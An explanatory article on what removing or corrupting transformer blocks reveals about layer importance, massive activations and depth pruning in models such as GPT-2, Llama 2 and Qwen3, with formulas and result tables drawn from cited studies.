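# What removing transformer blocks shows about depth, linearity and layer importance

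## What is a transformer block, and how can one be taken out?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Most of its computation happens in a stack of blocks (many papers call them layers), which share one design but have different learned weights. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 blocks and Mistral 7B has 32. Researchers can find out what a block contributes through ablation, which means removing or damaging the block in a trained model and measuring how much worse the predictions get. Engineers use ablation to make models smaller and faster, and others use it to study what a model's depth is for.

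Two patterns recur in these experiments. Removing one of the first blocks or the last one often harms the model's performance a great deal, while removing one from the middle harms it little, so a plot of damage against depth looks like a U. In some models, a linear map (multiplication by a matrix) also predicts most of what a late block does. Whether these patterns mean that the middle blocks do nothing and the late ones are trivial depends on how the blocks fit together and on exactly what the experimenter did to them.

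### From a token to a prediction

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Mistral 7B. The model keeps one vector for every position in the text, and its length is the same in every layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the earlier layers. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers interact only through it.

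Each block changes the stream in two steps. First, the attention sublayer moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and all earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from them, and adds the result to the token's stream. Later tokens get a weight of zero, so the model cannot use them. Second, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) processes each position separately. It widens the vector, typically by a factor of three or four, applies a nonlinear function, and brings the result back to the original width. In the phrase "So long and thanks for", only attention can carry information about "thanks" to the position of "for", where the model predicts the next word.

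After the last block, the model rescales the vector once more (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the same phrase, giving probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

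### The stack as a sum

Number the blocks from 0 and write xₖ for the residual stream as it enters block k. In the design that most current models share, the block consists of two additions:

yₖ = xₖ + Attention(Norm(xₖ))

xₖ₊₁ = yₖ + MLP(Norm(yₖ))

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The version in the Llama models divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of its width. Only the sublayers receive this rescaled copy, and the stream itself goes on as it was. The block's update, uₖ, is its output minus its input, xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, which is the same as the attention output plus the MLP output. Unrolling a stack of n blocks then gives

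xₙ = x₀ + u₀ + u₁ + … + uₙ₋₁

that is, the embedding plus the sum of all the updates.

This simple sum depends on where the normalisation sits. The original transformer normalised the stream after every addition, so each step also rescaled everything that earlier steps had added. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compared that arrangement with the one described above, which they call pre-layer normalisation. They showed that pre-layer normalisation keeps gradients well behaved at the start of training, so developers can drop a delicate warm-up phase. It has since become standard, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, still find it in most major models.

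However, the terms in this sum are not independent. Each block computes its update from the stream it receives, so u₁ depends on u₀, u₂ depends on both, and so on up the stack. The final normalisation then divides the total by its length, so the effect of one term on the prediction depends on all the others.

### What happens when a block goes missing

Take a model with only two blocks. Its output is

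x₂ = x₀ + u₀(x₀) + u₁(x₀ + u₀(x₀))

and after the deletion of block 0 it is

x₂ = x₀ + u₁(x₀)

The shortened model runs without errors because block 1 needs an input vector of the right width, and x₀ has that width. Removing blocks is easy in practice. A programmer simply rebuilds the list of layers without the unwanted ones, as *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) points out.

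Two things have changed between those formulas, however. The term u₀ is gone, and block 1 now computes its update from x₀, although throughout training it received x₀ + u₀. Gromov and colleagues call this a mismatch and argue that in general it should be very damaging. It also cascades, because in a taller stack every later block gets an input that differs from anything it met in training. They reasoned that deletion should therefore do more harm low in the stack than high up, and little harm where a block's output is close to its input. So the damage from a deletion reflects both what the block contributed and how well the rest of the model copes without it. (Sometimes the rest copes well because later parts make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.)

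This kind of experiment goes back to image recognition. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a 110-layer image classifier with 54 residual modules, then deleted one module at a time without retraining. Deleting a module that lowers the image's resolution did modest harm, and no other deletion made a noticeable difference, though they had expected the network to break. In VGG, an older design with no connections that bypass a layer, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. They explained the difference by counting paths. A signal can pass through each residual module or go around it, so n modules give 2ⁿ routes from input to output, and deleting one module leaves half of them open, whereas VGG has only one route. Error also rose smoothly as they deleted more modules or shuffled their order. They likened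 this to an ensemble, a group of networks whose averaged answer gets worse only gradually as members are removed, but acknowledged that residual networks are not strict ensembles.

### Measuring the damage

The basic measure is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over a text, and lower is better. A model that always split its probability evenly among ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. KL divergence compares the ablated model's predictions with the original model's, regardless of which token came next. To calculate it, experimenters multiply each token's original probability by the logarithm of the ratio of its original to its ablated probability, and add the results over the whole vocabulary. They then average over positions in the text.

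Suppose that the next word in the textbook phrase is "all", and that skipping block A or block B changes the four probabilities as follows (the ablated figures are invented):

| Model | all | the | your | that | Loss | Perplexity | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0 |
| Without block A | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.51 | 4.55 | 0.15 |
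| Without block B | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.35 |

Removing block A raises the loss, while removing block B leaves it unchanged. Removing B produces the larger KL divergence, however, because it redistributes probability among the wrong answers without changing the probability of the right one. Over a long text the two measures usually move together, but they can rank blocks differently. A block's importance score, meaning the rise in one of these quantities when that block alone is ablated, therefore depends on which quantity is used.

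A two-point rise in perplexity is a larger increase in loss for a good model than for a poor one. A rise from 5 to 7 increases the loss by 0.34, while a rise from 40 to 42 increases it by only 0.05. Jurafsky and Martin also warn that perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, which makes comparisons between models with different tokenizers unreliable. To account for different vocabulary sizes, Gromov and colleagues divide the loss by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is the loss of a model that guesses uniformly at random.

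### Ways to ablate a block

Deletion is only one option. The experiments on language models use five main interventions:

- Skipping a block means setting its output equal to its input, so that its update is zero. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, do this to whole blocks, and other researchers skip only the attention or only the MLP.
- Replacing the update with its average means recording what the block adds over a sample of text and then adding the mean of those updates at every position. Siddiqui, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *A deeper look at depth pruning of LLMs*, call this an "emulated update".
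- Two-bit corruption keeps the block in place but rounds its weights so coarsely that each can take only four values. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, applied it separately to the attention and the MLP of GPT-2's blocks and measured the KL divergence.
- Linear replacement puts a fitted matrix in the place of a block or of its MLP. Salfati replaced Mistral 7B's last block, with 218 million parameters, by a linear map with 6.3 million, and *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) describes the same operation on MLPs in GPT-2 Medium. R-squared, the share of the variance in a block's update that the map predicts, measures the fit.
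- Removing a run of blocks means deleting several consecutive ones and feeding the input of the first to whatever block followed the last. Healing, a short fine-tuning, often comes afterwards, so that the remaining weights can adjust to the gap.

These interventions can give different results for the same block. Two-bit corruption can be harsher than deletion, even though it leaves the block in place. Setting every weight in a block to zero would be the same as skipping it, leaving aside any constant terms, because the block would add nothing. *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (2026), a study of how coarsely each part of a model can store its weights, reports a case where rounding produced a larger weight error than zeroing would. Two-bit rounding of most of block 0 in a 32-block model left a mean relative weight error of 1.015, compared with exactly 1 for all zeros. The rounded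 block still adds an update, which may be badly wrong. A high KL divergence after corruption can therefore come from the loss of something useful, from injected noise, or from both. The figure comes from one model and one rounding scheme, so it does not show that Salfati's rounding of GPT-2 caused an equally large error.

Replacing an update with its average can do less damage than skipping it, or more. Siddiqui and colleagues found that it did less in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. With several blocks removed, adding back their average updates improved accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by about five percentage points at some stages. This is the expected result, because the average keeps the stream closer to what later blocks normally receive. But in Salfati's test on the MLP of Mistral 7B's last block, skipping the MLP raised perplexity by 3.05, while substituting its average output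 raised it by 4.51. Salfati thinks this MLP is useful for how its output varies from token to token, which explains why a constant is a poor substitute but not why it does more damage than skipping the MLP.

### Massive activations

A possible explanation is that, in many models, a few values in the residual stream are enormous. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude at that depth. In one example from Llama 2 7B, the largest value is about 2,600 and the median about 0.2. At most four of roughly 40,000 values qualify there. They always occur in the same two of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

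The model fails without these few values, even though they hardly depend on the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero at the depth where they first appear, the perplexity of Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text went from 5.47 to infinity. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. Setting the massive values to their average over many texts left perplexity at 5.47, so the researchers concluded that they work as constants stored in the stream.

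Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced where the huge values appear and disappear. One or two early sublayers, mostly MLPs, add them to the residual stream. They persist because the stream is a sum and the middle blocks add almost nothing in those dimensions. Near the top, one or a few sublayers cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in block 1 adds the huge values and the MLP in block 30 cancels them. Skipping either block would therefore disturb the stream far more than skipping an ordinary block.

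Mistral 7B is also among the models with massive activations. If the MLP in its last block helps cancel them, its output is very large on a few tokens and ordinary on the rest. An average over all tokens would then add part of that large correction to tokens that don't need it, which would be worse than no update at all. This is a guess that Salfati did not test, but it would be easy to check by recomputing the average without the affected tokens and seeing whether the extra damage disappears.

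## Which blocks hurt most when removed one at a time?

In almost every language model that researchers have tested, removing the first block does the most damage, usually by a wide margin. Removing the last block does unusually large damage in some models but not in others, and the result can also depend on the kind of ablation and the measure of damage. The left arm of the U-shaped damage curve is therefore much better established than the right.

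### The U in GPT-2

Salfati applied two-bit corruption to the smallest GPT-2, one block at a time. The table shows the resulting KL divergence on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Blocks | KL divergence | Sublayer that matters more |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 3 to 4.5 | Attention |
| 3–6 | 0.5 to 1.0 | MLP |
| 7–10 | 0.23 to 0.27 | Neither |
| 11 | 1.1 | Attention |

Corrupting one of the first three blocks moves the predictions more than ten times as far as corrupting one of blocks 7 to 10. For the last block, block 11, the factor is about four. Without block 11, the effect would decrease with depth.

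Salfati also corrupted the attention and the MLP separately. In block 0, the attention scored 4.7 and the MLP 1.1. In blocks 2 to 4, the attention scored 0.2 to 0.3, while the MLPs ranged from 0.3 to 2.1. Both scored below 0.3 in blocks 5 to 9. In block 11, the attention again scored higher, at 0.80 against 0.18 for the MLP. Salfati names four phases based on these figures: context building (block 0), feature construction (blocks 2 to 4), refinement (blocks 5 to 9) and prediction assembly (block 11).

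Blocks 1 and 10 belong to none of the phases, and Salfati's two sets of figures differ on block 2, with attention dominating in one and the MLP in the other. The phase names are also guesses about function, since KL divergence measures only how much the predictions changed. The whole profile comes from a small sample of text and one small model, whose blocks were damaged in a way that can be harsher than deletion.

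### Skipping, swapping and the "cornerstone" layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, used gentler interventions on more models. They skipped each block in turn, or swapped it with its neighbour, in four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, a family of open research models. Without retraining, the models typically kept 72 to 95% of their original next-token prediction accuracy when the affected blocks were away from the ends of the stack. Swapping two neighbouring blocks did less harm than skipping one, which suggests that a block can still be useful when it runs slightly out of order.

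Skipping or swapping the first block was catastrophic in all eight models, which spread their probability thinly over many tokens rather than getting stuck on one. Swapping the last two blocks had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. This doesn't contradict Salfati's spike at block 11, because a swap leaves both blocks working, whereas two-bit rounding wrecks one of them. But it does mean that whether damage rises at the last blocks of GPT-2 depends on the intervention.

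Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, skipped single blocks in Llama 2 7B and switched neighbouring ones, then scored the model on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a passage. The model performed well except when the change involved the first few or last few blocks, and skipping the early ones was catastrophic. They also compared the residual stream at different depths by cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way). In the larger Llama 2 13B, the depths fell into groups: block 0, blocks 1 to 3, a long middle, and the last block or two. The groups suggest that the ends of the stack use a different representation from the middle, so a block does badly when a deletion changes the kind of vector it receives.

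*Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, 2024) reports that the damage comes mostly from removing a few early sublayers. Zhang et al. identified these "cornerstone layers" with Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over many combinations of removals. They then removed every attention sublayer and every MLP one at a time and tested the models on six sets of questions about reading, science and common sense.

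| Model | Cornerstone sublayers | Average accuracy drop, cornerstone | Average accuracy drop, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Attention 0, MLP 0, MLP 1 | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | Attention 0, MLP 0, MLP 3 | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Attention 0, MLP 0, MLP 1 | 23.5% | 1.3% |

Removing a cornerstone usually reduced the Llama models to random guessing. Mixtral, whose MLPs are each a set of eight "expert" networks, stayed above chance on five of the six tests. No late sublayer was a cornerstone in any model. However, accuracy on such questions is a coarse measure, because predictions can shift a good deal before the top answer changes. A modest rise in damage toward the last blocks could therefore go unnoticed.

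### Sweeps of newer models

In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) report the broadest sweep so far. They bypassed each block of ten Qwen3 and Llama models, one at a time, and recorded the rise in loss on ten tasks, including coding, arithmetic and reading. The table gives block 0's share of the rise in loss summed over all the single removals. For five of the models, they also list the blocks whose removal typically raises the loss most.

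| Model | Blocks | Block 0's share of the damage | Last block among the costliest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 89% | not listed |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 94% | not listed |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 61% | no |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 60% | not listed |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 60% | no |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 60% | yes |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 32% | not listed |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 49% | not listed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 54% | yes |
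| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 61% | no |

In Qwen3-8B, removing block 0 does about 50 times as much damage as removing one of the other 35 blocks does on average. The damage from removing blocks near the end is much less consistent. Even in Qwen3-32B, the last block was among the eight most damaging to remove on only three of the ten tasks, while block 0 was among them on all ten. The other blocks that do the most damage when removed are scattered through the stack and vary by task.

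Block 0's dominance has no consistent relation to model size. Its share falls with size among the Qwen3 models and rises among the Llamas. *AutoCompress* (Thorat, 2026) reports a decline in GPT-2-style models. Thorat zeroed one block at a time and measured the average squared change in the model's output. Block 0 scored 3.6 in models of 6, 16 and 24 blocks, while the highest score for any other block was 0.054 in the two smaller models and 0.263 in the largest. The ratio between block 0 and the next highest block therefore fell from 67 to 13.7. An identical score of 3.6 in three different models is odd, and Thorat does not explain it, so the trend needs a second measurement.

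*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already found an early peak in damage with no second rise at the last blocks. The first block was the only one whose removal seriously hurt the model, and removing any other single block barely changed perplexity.

| Study | Models | Ablation and measure | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salfati | GPT-2 (smallest) | Two-bit rounding, KL divergence | U |
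| Sun, Pickett and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Skipping and switching, LAMBADA | U |
| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia | Skipping and swapping, KL divergence | Early peak in all, right arm in some |
| Abbes and colleagues | Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Skipping, task loss | Early peak in all, last block costly in two of five |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3, Mixtral | Skipping sublayers, accuracy | Early peak |
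| Thorat | Small GPT-2 models, GPT-2 Medium | Zeroing, change in output | Early peak |

Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are closely related models with the same 32-block design. Yet in one study the last block is among those that hurt most when removed, while in the other nothing near the end stands out. The first study skipped whole blocks and measured loss, and the second skipped sublayers and measured accuracy. At least part of the disagreement about the late blocks probably comes from these differences in method rather than from the models.

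Some experimental designs produce other patterns of damage across depth. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) zeroed activations at one depth and measured how well the later layers still separated the meanings of ambiguous words. In GPT-2, the damage was almost total across the first half of the stack and then dropped steeply. Qwen2.5-32B behaved similarly, with the drop at about block 30 of 64. In Llama-3.2-3B, the internal distinctions survived well, but the predictions were vulnerable at every depth. A score that counts damage in later layers makes early ablations look more harmful, because a late ablation leaves few layers in which damage can appear.

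Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, replaced each block's weights in the 30-block SmolLM2-135M with the average of its two neighbours' weights. Perplexity rose sharply for block 1 and blocks 8 to 11, and less sharply for blocks 27 and 28. Replacing block 11 did the most damage, raising perplexity by more than 63,000%. This design cannot test the two end blocks, which have only one neighbour each, so their recorded damage of zero is uninformative. When Wietrzykowski instead added random noise to the weights, perplexity rose from 22.6 to 38.6 for block 0 and to 1,289 for block 29, the last one. This reverses the usual pattern, in which the first block matters more than the last. The test text was only ten sentences, but the contrast suggests that adding noise to weights or substituting them is not a reliable stand-in for removing a block.

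### How flat is the middle?

Removing one middle block raises perplexity slightly. In *No Free Swap* (2026), skipping block 5, 13 or 15 of GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% or 5.4%, respectively. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026), 21 of the 31 blocks tested in Llama 2 7B each raised perplexity by less than 0.5 points when removed. Block 12 had the smallest effect, at 0.22 points. In Mistral 7B, the least harmful blocks to remove were 23 to 27 out of 32, so the blocks that matter least can lie well past the middle.

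The middle blocks compute different things, but each can still contribute when its input comes from an unusual place in the stack. Sun, Pickett and colleagues altered the middle blocks and left both ends of the stack unchanged. Replacing the middle blocks with copies of the centre one was the most harmful change they tried, much worse than skipping those blocks. Running them in reverse or random order did less harm than skipping them. The order mattered most for mathematics and reasoning questions.

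They also fed the same input to all the middle blocks at once and averaged the outputs. Judged by the median score over all the tests, this beat skipping the blocks. As they ran more blocks in parallel, performance declined gradually on every test except the one of mathematical word problems. Repeating the parallel step several times improved the results, and the best number of repeats grew roughly in proportion to the number of blocks. They suggest that some blocks contribute only after others have prepared the input. The arithmetic offers a simpler reason. Averaging the outputs of M blocks gives

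x + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M) / M

so a single pass adds only one M-th of the combined update. Repeating the step restores some of the missing size. Both effects may be at work, and adding the updates without dividing by M would help to separate them.

### Lad and colleagues' four stages

Lad and colleagues took the contrast between the ends and the middle as a clue that a model works in stages. They looked for other evidence in 16 models from five families, and proposed four:

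- In detokenization, the early blocks join fragments of text into words and names. Attention there leans heavily towards nearby tokens. One attention head in Pythia 2.8B carries information from the earlier pieces of a word such as "shenanigans" to its last piece.
- In feature engineering, the model works out what the text means without yet settling on a next token. Simple classifiers that read the residual stream were best at telling a river bank from a robbed bank near the middle of the stack.
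- In prediction ensembling, which starts around the midpoint, many neurons push up the probability of particular tokens. These are most common at about 85% of the depth.
- In residual sharpening, near the end, neurons that push particular tokens down outnumber those that push tokens up, and the MLPs' outputs grow.

Much of the evidence for the timing comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream partway through the model. This gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. These predictions stay vague through the first half of the model and then narrow steadily. Running a stretch of five later blocks twice narrowed the final prediction further, which fits the idea that late blocks sharpen it.

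The scheme resembles Salfati's phases, and both begin with attention gathering context, but they differ at the end of the stack. In Salfati's results, the damage at GPT-2's last block came mainly through attention, whereas residual sharpening concerns MLP neurons. Counting neurons does not measure damage, so both observations could be true, but together they do not establish what the last block does. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate and allow several stages to overlap within one block.

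### The cost of removing a block, to first order

A little calculus shows what the damage from one removal depends on. Let uₖ be the update of block k in a stack of n blocks, and let x stand for the residual stream at all positions together. Skipping block k changes its output by −uₖ. Suppose that this change is small. A small change δ at the input of a later block j comes out as

δ + Jⱼδ = (I + Jⱼ)δ

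The identity matrix I represents the part that the residual stream carries straight past the block. Jⱼ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of block j's update with respect to its input. Passing the change through every later block gives the change in the final stream:

δxₙ ≈ −(I + Jₙ₋₁) … (I + Jₖ₊₂)(I + Jₖ₊₁)uₖ

If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to xₙ, the change in the loss is the inner product of the two:

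ΔL ≈ −g · (I + Jₙ₋₁) … (I + Jₖ₊₁)uₖ

Abbes and colleagues derive this expression but omit the minus sign, which is needed because they define the quantity as a rise in loss. By the chain rule, carrying g backwards through the same product gives the gradient of the loss at block k's output, where the block's update joins the stream. To first order, the rise in loss from removing the block is therefore minus the inner product of its update and that gradient. Removal hurts when the update moves the stream in a direction that lowers the loss.

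For the last block, the product is empty and the effect of removing the block is −g · uₙ₋₁. For block 0 of a 32-block model, the product has 31 factors, which multiply out to 2³¹ terms, one for each way of passing through or around the later blocks. An early block's update therefore has more routes to the output, but it does not necessarily matter more, because the terms can have opposite signs and the product can shrink or rotate an update as easily as enlarge it. Thirty-one later blocks would multiply a disturbance by about 19 if each enlarged it by 10%, but would leave less than 4% of it if each shrank it by 10%. Abbes and colleagues accept that the formula does not force early blocks to dominate, though they still see in it a structural bias towards the input side.

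They also prove, under several assumptions, a lower bound on how much of the damage must fall in the first half of the stack:

κ / (κ + n(1 + β)ⁿ)

Here κ is the smallest ratio of block 0's average update size to another block's, and β is an upper limit on the size of the Jacobians. The bound is very weak for deep models. With 32 blocks, κ = 50 and β = 0.1, it guarantees only that the first half of the blocks accounts for at least about 7% of the damage, far less than block 0 alone usually causes. The theorem is therefore consistent with the early peak but does little to explain it.

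The approximation is also least reliable where the damage is greatest. It assumes a small update, and its error grows with the square of the update's size. When an experimenter skips a single sublayer, the first-order term should even be close to zero on average. Training adjusts the scale of an MLP's output, so at an exact minimum of the training loss, making that output slightly larger or smaller would not change the average loss. The first-order estimate of the damage from removing the MLP would therefore average zero. Real training stops short of an exact minimum, and experimenters test on other text, but much of the measured damage probably still comes from the larger, nonlinear effects that the formula leaves out.

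### Why the first blocks cost so much

Block 0 is the only block that takes the raw embedding as its input, so deleting it gives the rest of the model unfamiliar input. Lad and colleagues regard block 0 as an extension of the embedding because it converts each token's vector into the form that later blocks use. Zhang and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis for their cornerstone layers.

Lad and colleagues go further and describe the first block's output as a function of the current token alone. That can't be strictly true, because block 0's attention also uses earlier tokens, but it could be nearly true if those tokens contribute little to the output. Salfati found that corrupting block 0's attention did over four times as much damage as corrupting its MLP. This doesn't settle how much context matters, because badly rounded attention also adds noise to the inputs of the MLP and all later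 blocks. A cleaner test would replace block 0's update with a lookup table of its average for each token in the vocabulary. Any remaining damage would come from losing the part of the update that depends on context.

Massive activations are another likely cause. Llama 2 7B fails without the ones its block 1 creates, so a block that writes such values can be indispensable whatever else it does. This would also explain why, in Zhang and colleagues' list, a single MLP in block 1 or block 3 matters greatly while its neighbours hardly matter. They did not look for massive activations, so the link is a guess, but it is easy to test by checking whether the huge values first appear right after that MLP.

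GPT-2 shows some sign of the same thing. Salfati found that after block 3, two of the 768 directions in its residual stream held 90% of the variance. A few enormous values would produce this pattern. If the early blocks write those values, part of the damage from removing these blocks may come from losing a few near-constant values rather than elaborate processing of the text.

### Why the last block sometimes does too

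When an early or middle block is removed, later blocks can make up for some of the loss. Only the final normalisation and the output matrix follow the last block, and neither can adapt to its removal. But there are also no later blocks to amplify the error, as seems to happen when block 0 is removed. The lack of self-repair alone therefore does not guarantee that removing the last block will do more damage. The block must also contribute something that the prediction needs.

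Lad and colleagues found that the MLPs' outputs grew towards the end of the stack in all 16 of their models, so the last block probably makes a large update in many models. If that update lowers the probability of unsuitable tokens, skipping the block would leave those tokens with too much probability. This could raise the loss noticeably while often leaving the top-ranked token unchanged, which would help explain why the damage from removing the last block is easier to see in loss than in accuracy.

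Massive activations may also add to the damage near the end, because a late block (the last but one in Llama 2 7B) cancels them. Without that block, the final normalisation would divide the affected vectors by a length dominated by one or two huge values, shrinking the other values to almost nothing. This would ruin the model's predictions at those positions, but a text has very few of them. If the loss rose by 8 at each of two tokens in a 256-token sample, the average loss would rise by about 0.06, roughly the same as from skipping a middle block of GPT-2 Medium. This direct effect would be too small to explain a large rise in loss from removing late blocks on long texts, though it would matter more on short ones.

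## How many deep blocks can be removed together, and which abilities go first?

Removing one middle or late block usually does little harm to performance, so engineers who want a smaller model try removing several. Llama 2 models can lose about half of their blocks before their scores on a multiple-choice exam collapse. Mathematical ability declines after far fewer removals. In one recent reasoning model, removing two or three blocks eliminates most of the benefit of thinking for longer.

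The claim that deep blocks are largely dispensable comes mainly from Gromov and colleagues (released in 2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They tested seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters: three sizes of Llama 2, two of Qwen, Mistral 7B and Phi-2.

### Choosing, deleting and healing

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose n, the number of blocks to remove.
2. For every possible starting block k, measure how far the residual stream turns between the input of block k and the input of block k + n.
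3. Delete the run of n blocks with the smallest turn.
4. If necessary, heal the model.

The measure in step 2 is the angular distance:

d(xₖ, xₖ₊ₙ) = (1/π) arccos( xₖ · xₖ₊ₙ / (‖xₖ‖ ‖xₖ₊ₙ‖) )

The fraction in brackets is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The distance is 0 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Gromov and colleagues computed this distance at the last token of each text, the only position whose vector depends on the whole text. They averaged it over 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web pages.

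The smallest distances were mostly deep in the stack. Runs that included the last block usually had the largest or nearly the largest distances, so the procedure tends to keep that block. The two Qwen models also had patches of high similarity among their early blocks.

Healing used QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little memory. It stores the original weights in four bits each, keeps them fixed, and trains small matrices added to them, in this case only in the MLPs. Each model trained on 164 or 328 million tokens of C4. Llama 2's original training used about two trillion tokens, so healing added less than 0.02% to that and left little opportunity to relearn lost facts.

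### Where exam scores collapse

As Gromov and colleagues removed more blocks, accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to 25%, the score for guessing among four options. The point of collapse depended on the model. (The last column converts their percentages into blocks.)

| Model | Blocks | Share removed at collapse | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B | 32, 40 and 80 | 45–55% | about 14–18, 18–22 and 36–44 |
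| Mistral 7B | 32 | 35% | about 11 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 25% | 8 |
| Qwen 7B and 14B | 32 and 40 | 20% | about 6 and 8 |

Healing raised MMLU scores only modestly and allowed slightly more blocks to be removed before the scores collapsed. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, showed the same plateau and collapse, though healing helped more there. The healed MMLU scores may be slightly inflated, because the default healing settings did harm in three of the models and the researchers then used MMLU itself to choose the size of the added matrices. In Mistral 7B, smaller matrices improved the MMLU score but made next-token prediction worse.

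They also tried a simpler rule that needs no measurement: keep the last block and delete the n blocks just before it. In a 32-block model with n = 8, this removes blocks 23 to 30 and keeps block 31. Without healing, Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell quickly towards chance and its loss climbed after only a few deletions. With healing, the rule nearly matched the similarity-based choice on MMLU, BoolQ and loss. They concluded that healing repairs the mismatch where the two ends of the cut meet and does not teach the model anything new. The small amount of training supports this, as does the finding that two different cuts gave almost the same results after healing.

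### Loss keeps rising while accuracy stays flat

After healing, the loss on ordinary text rose slowly and roughly linearly with the number of deleted blocks, with no jump where MMLU scores collapsed. In Llama 2 70B, this continued until at least 80% of the blocks had been deleted.

A gradual loss of facts would not easily explain an abrupt fall to chance, since different questions need different facts and should fail at different points. The model seems more likely to have lost a skill that all the questions require, such as matching an answer to its letter. That skill matters little for predicting web text, which would explain why the prediction loss shows no jump. Gromov and colleagues leave the question open. Asking for the same facts without answer options would help test this explanation.

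Another group found the same split between accuracy and loss at about the same time. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, ranked individual blocks by a score called Block Influence:

BIₖ = 1 − average of xₖ · xₖ₊₁ / (‖xₖ‖ ‖xₖ₊₁‖)

ShortGPT removes the blocks with the lowest Block Influence, which is one minus the cosine between a block's input and its output, averaged over all tokens. The removed blocks need not be neighbours. Block Influence is closely related to angular distance. A cosine of 0.99 gives a Block Influence of 0.01 and an angular distance of about 0.045. Both measures ignore length, so a block that doubled every vector would score zero on either.

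The table shows what happened to a compressed version of Llama 2 7B with 32 blocks.

| Blocks removed | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.03 | 43.2% |
| 1 | 8.37 | 42.9% |
| 3 | 9.44 | 42.3% |
| 5 | 11.42 | 43.2% |
| 8 | 22.29 | 41.7% |
| 9 | 40.78 | 43.4% |

With nine blocks gone, perplexity was five times as high and the exam score had not moved. The gain in speed was only 19%.

### Which abilities go first

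Gromov and colleagues tested pruned versions of Llama 2 70B on two benchmarks to see how the rising loss affected the model's abilities. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that require a worked solution. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible ending for a short description. Scores on both began to fall with the first deletions. The researchers suggested that early blocks matter most for storing knowledge, and that deep ones are useful for harder computations such as mathematical reasoning.

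A drop in HellaSwag score is weaker evidence of lost reasoning ability than a drop in GSM8K score. HellaSwag compares the probabilities the model gives to whole sentences, so it is close to a measure of next-token prediction. A rise in next-token loss could therefore lower the score even if the model reasons as well as before.

Men and colleagues compared ShortGPT with LaCo, a method that merges neighbouring blocks instead of deleting them. Both methods reduced Llama 2 7B by 27% without retraining.

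| Version of Llama 2 7B | MMLU | HellaSwag | XSum (summarising news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.4 | 71.3 | 19.4 |
| ShortGPT | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.7 |
| LaCo | 26.5 | 55.7 | 15.6 |

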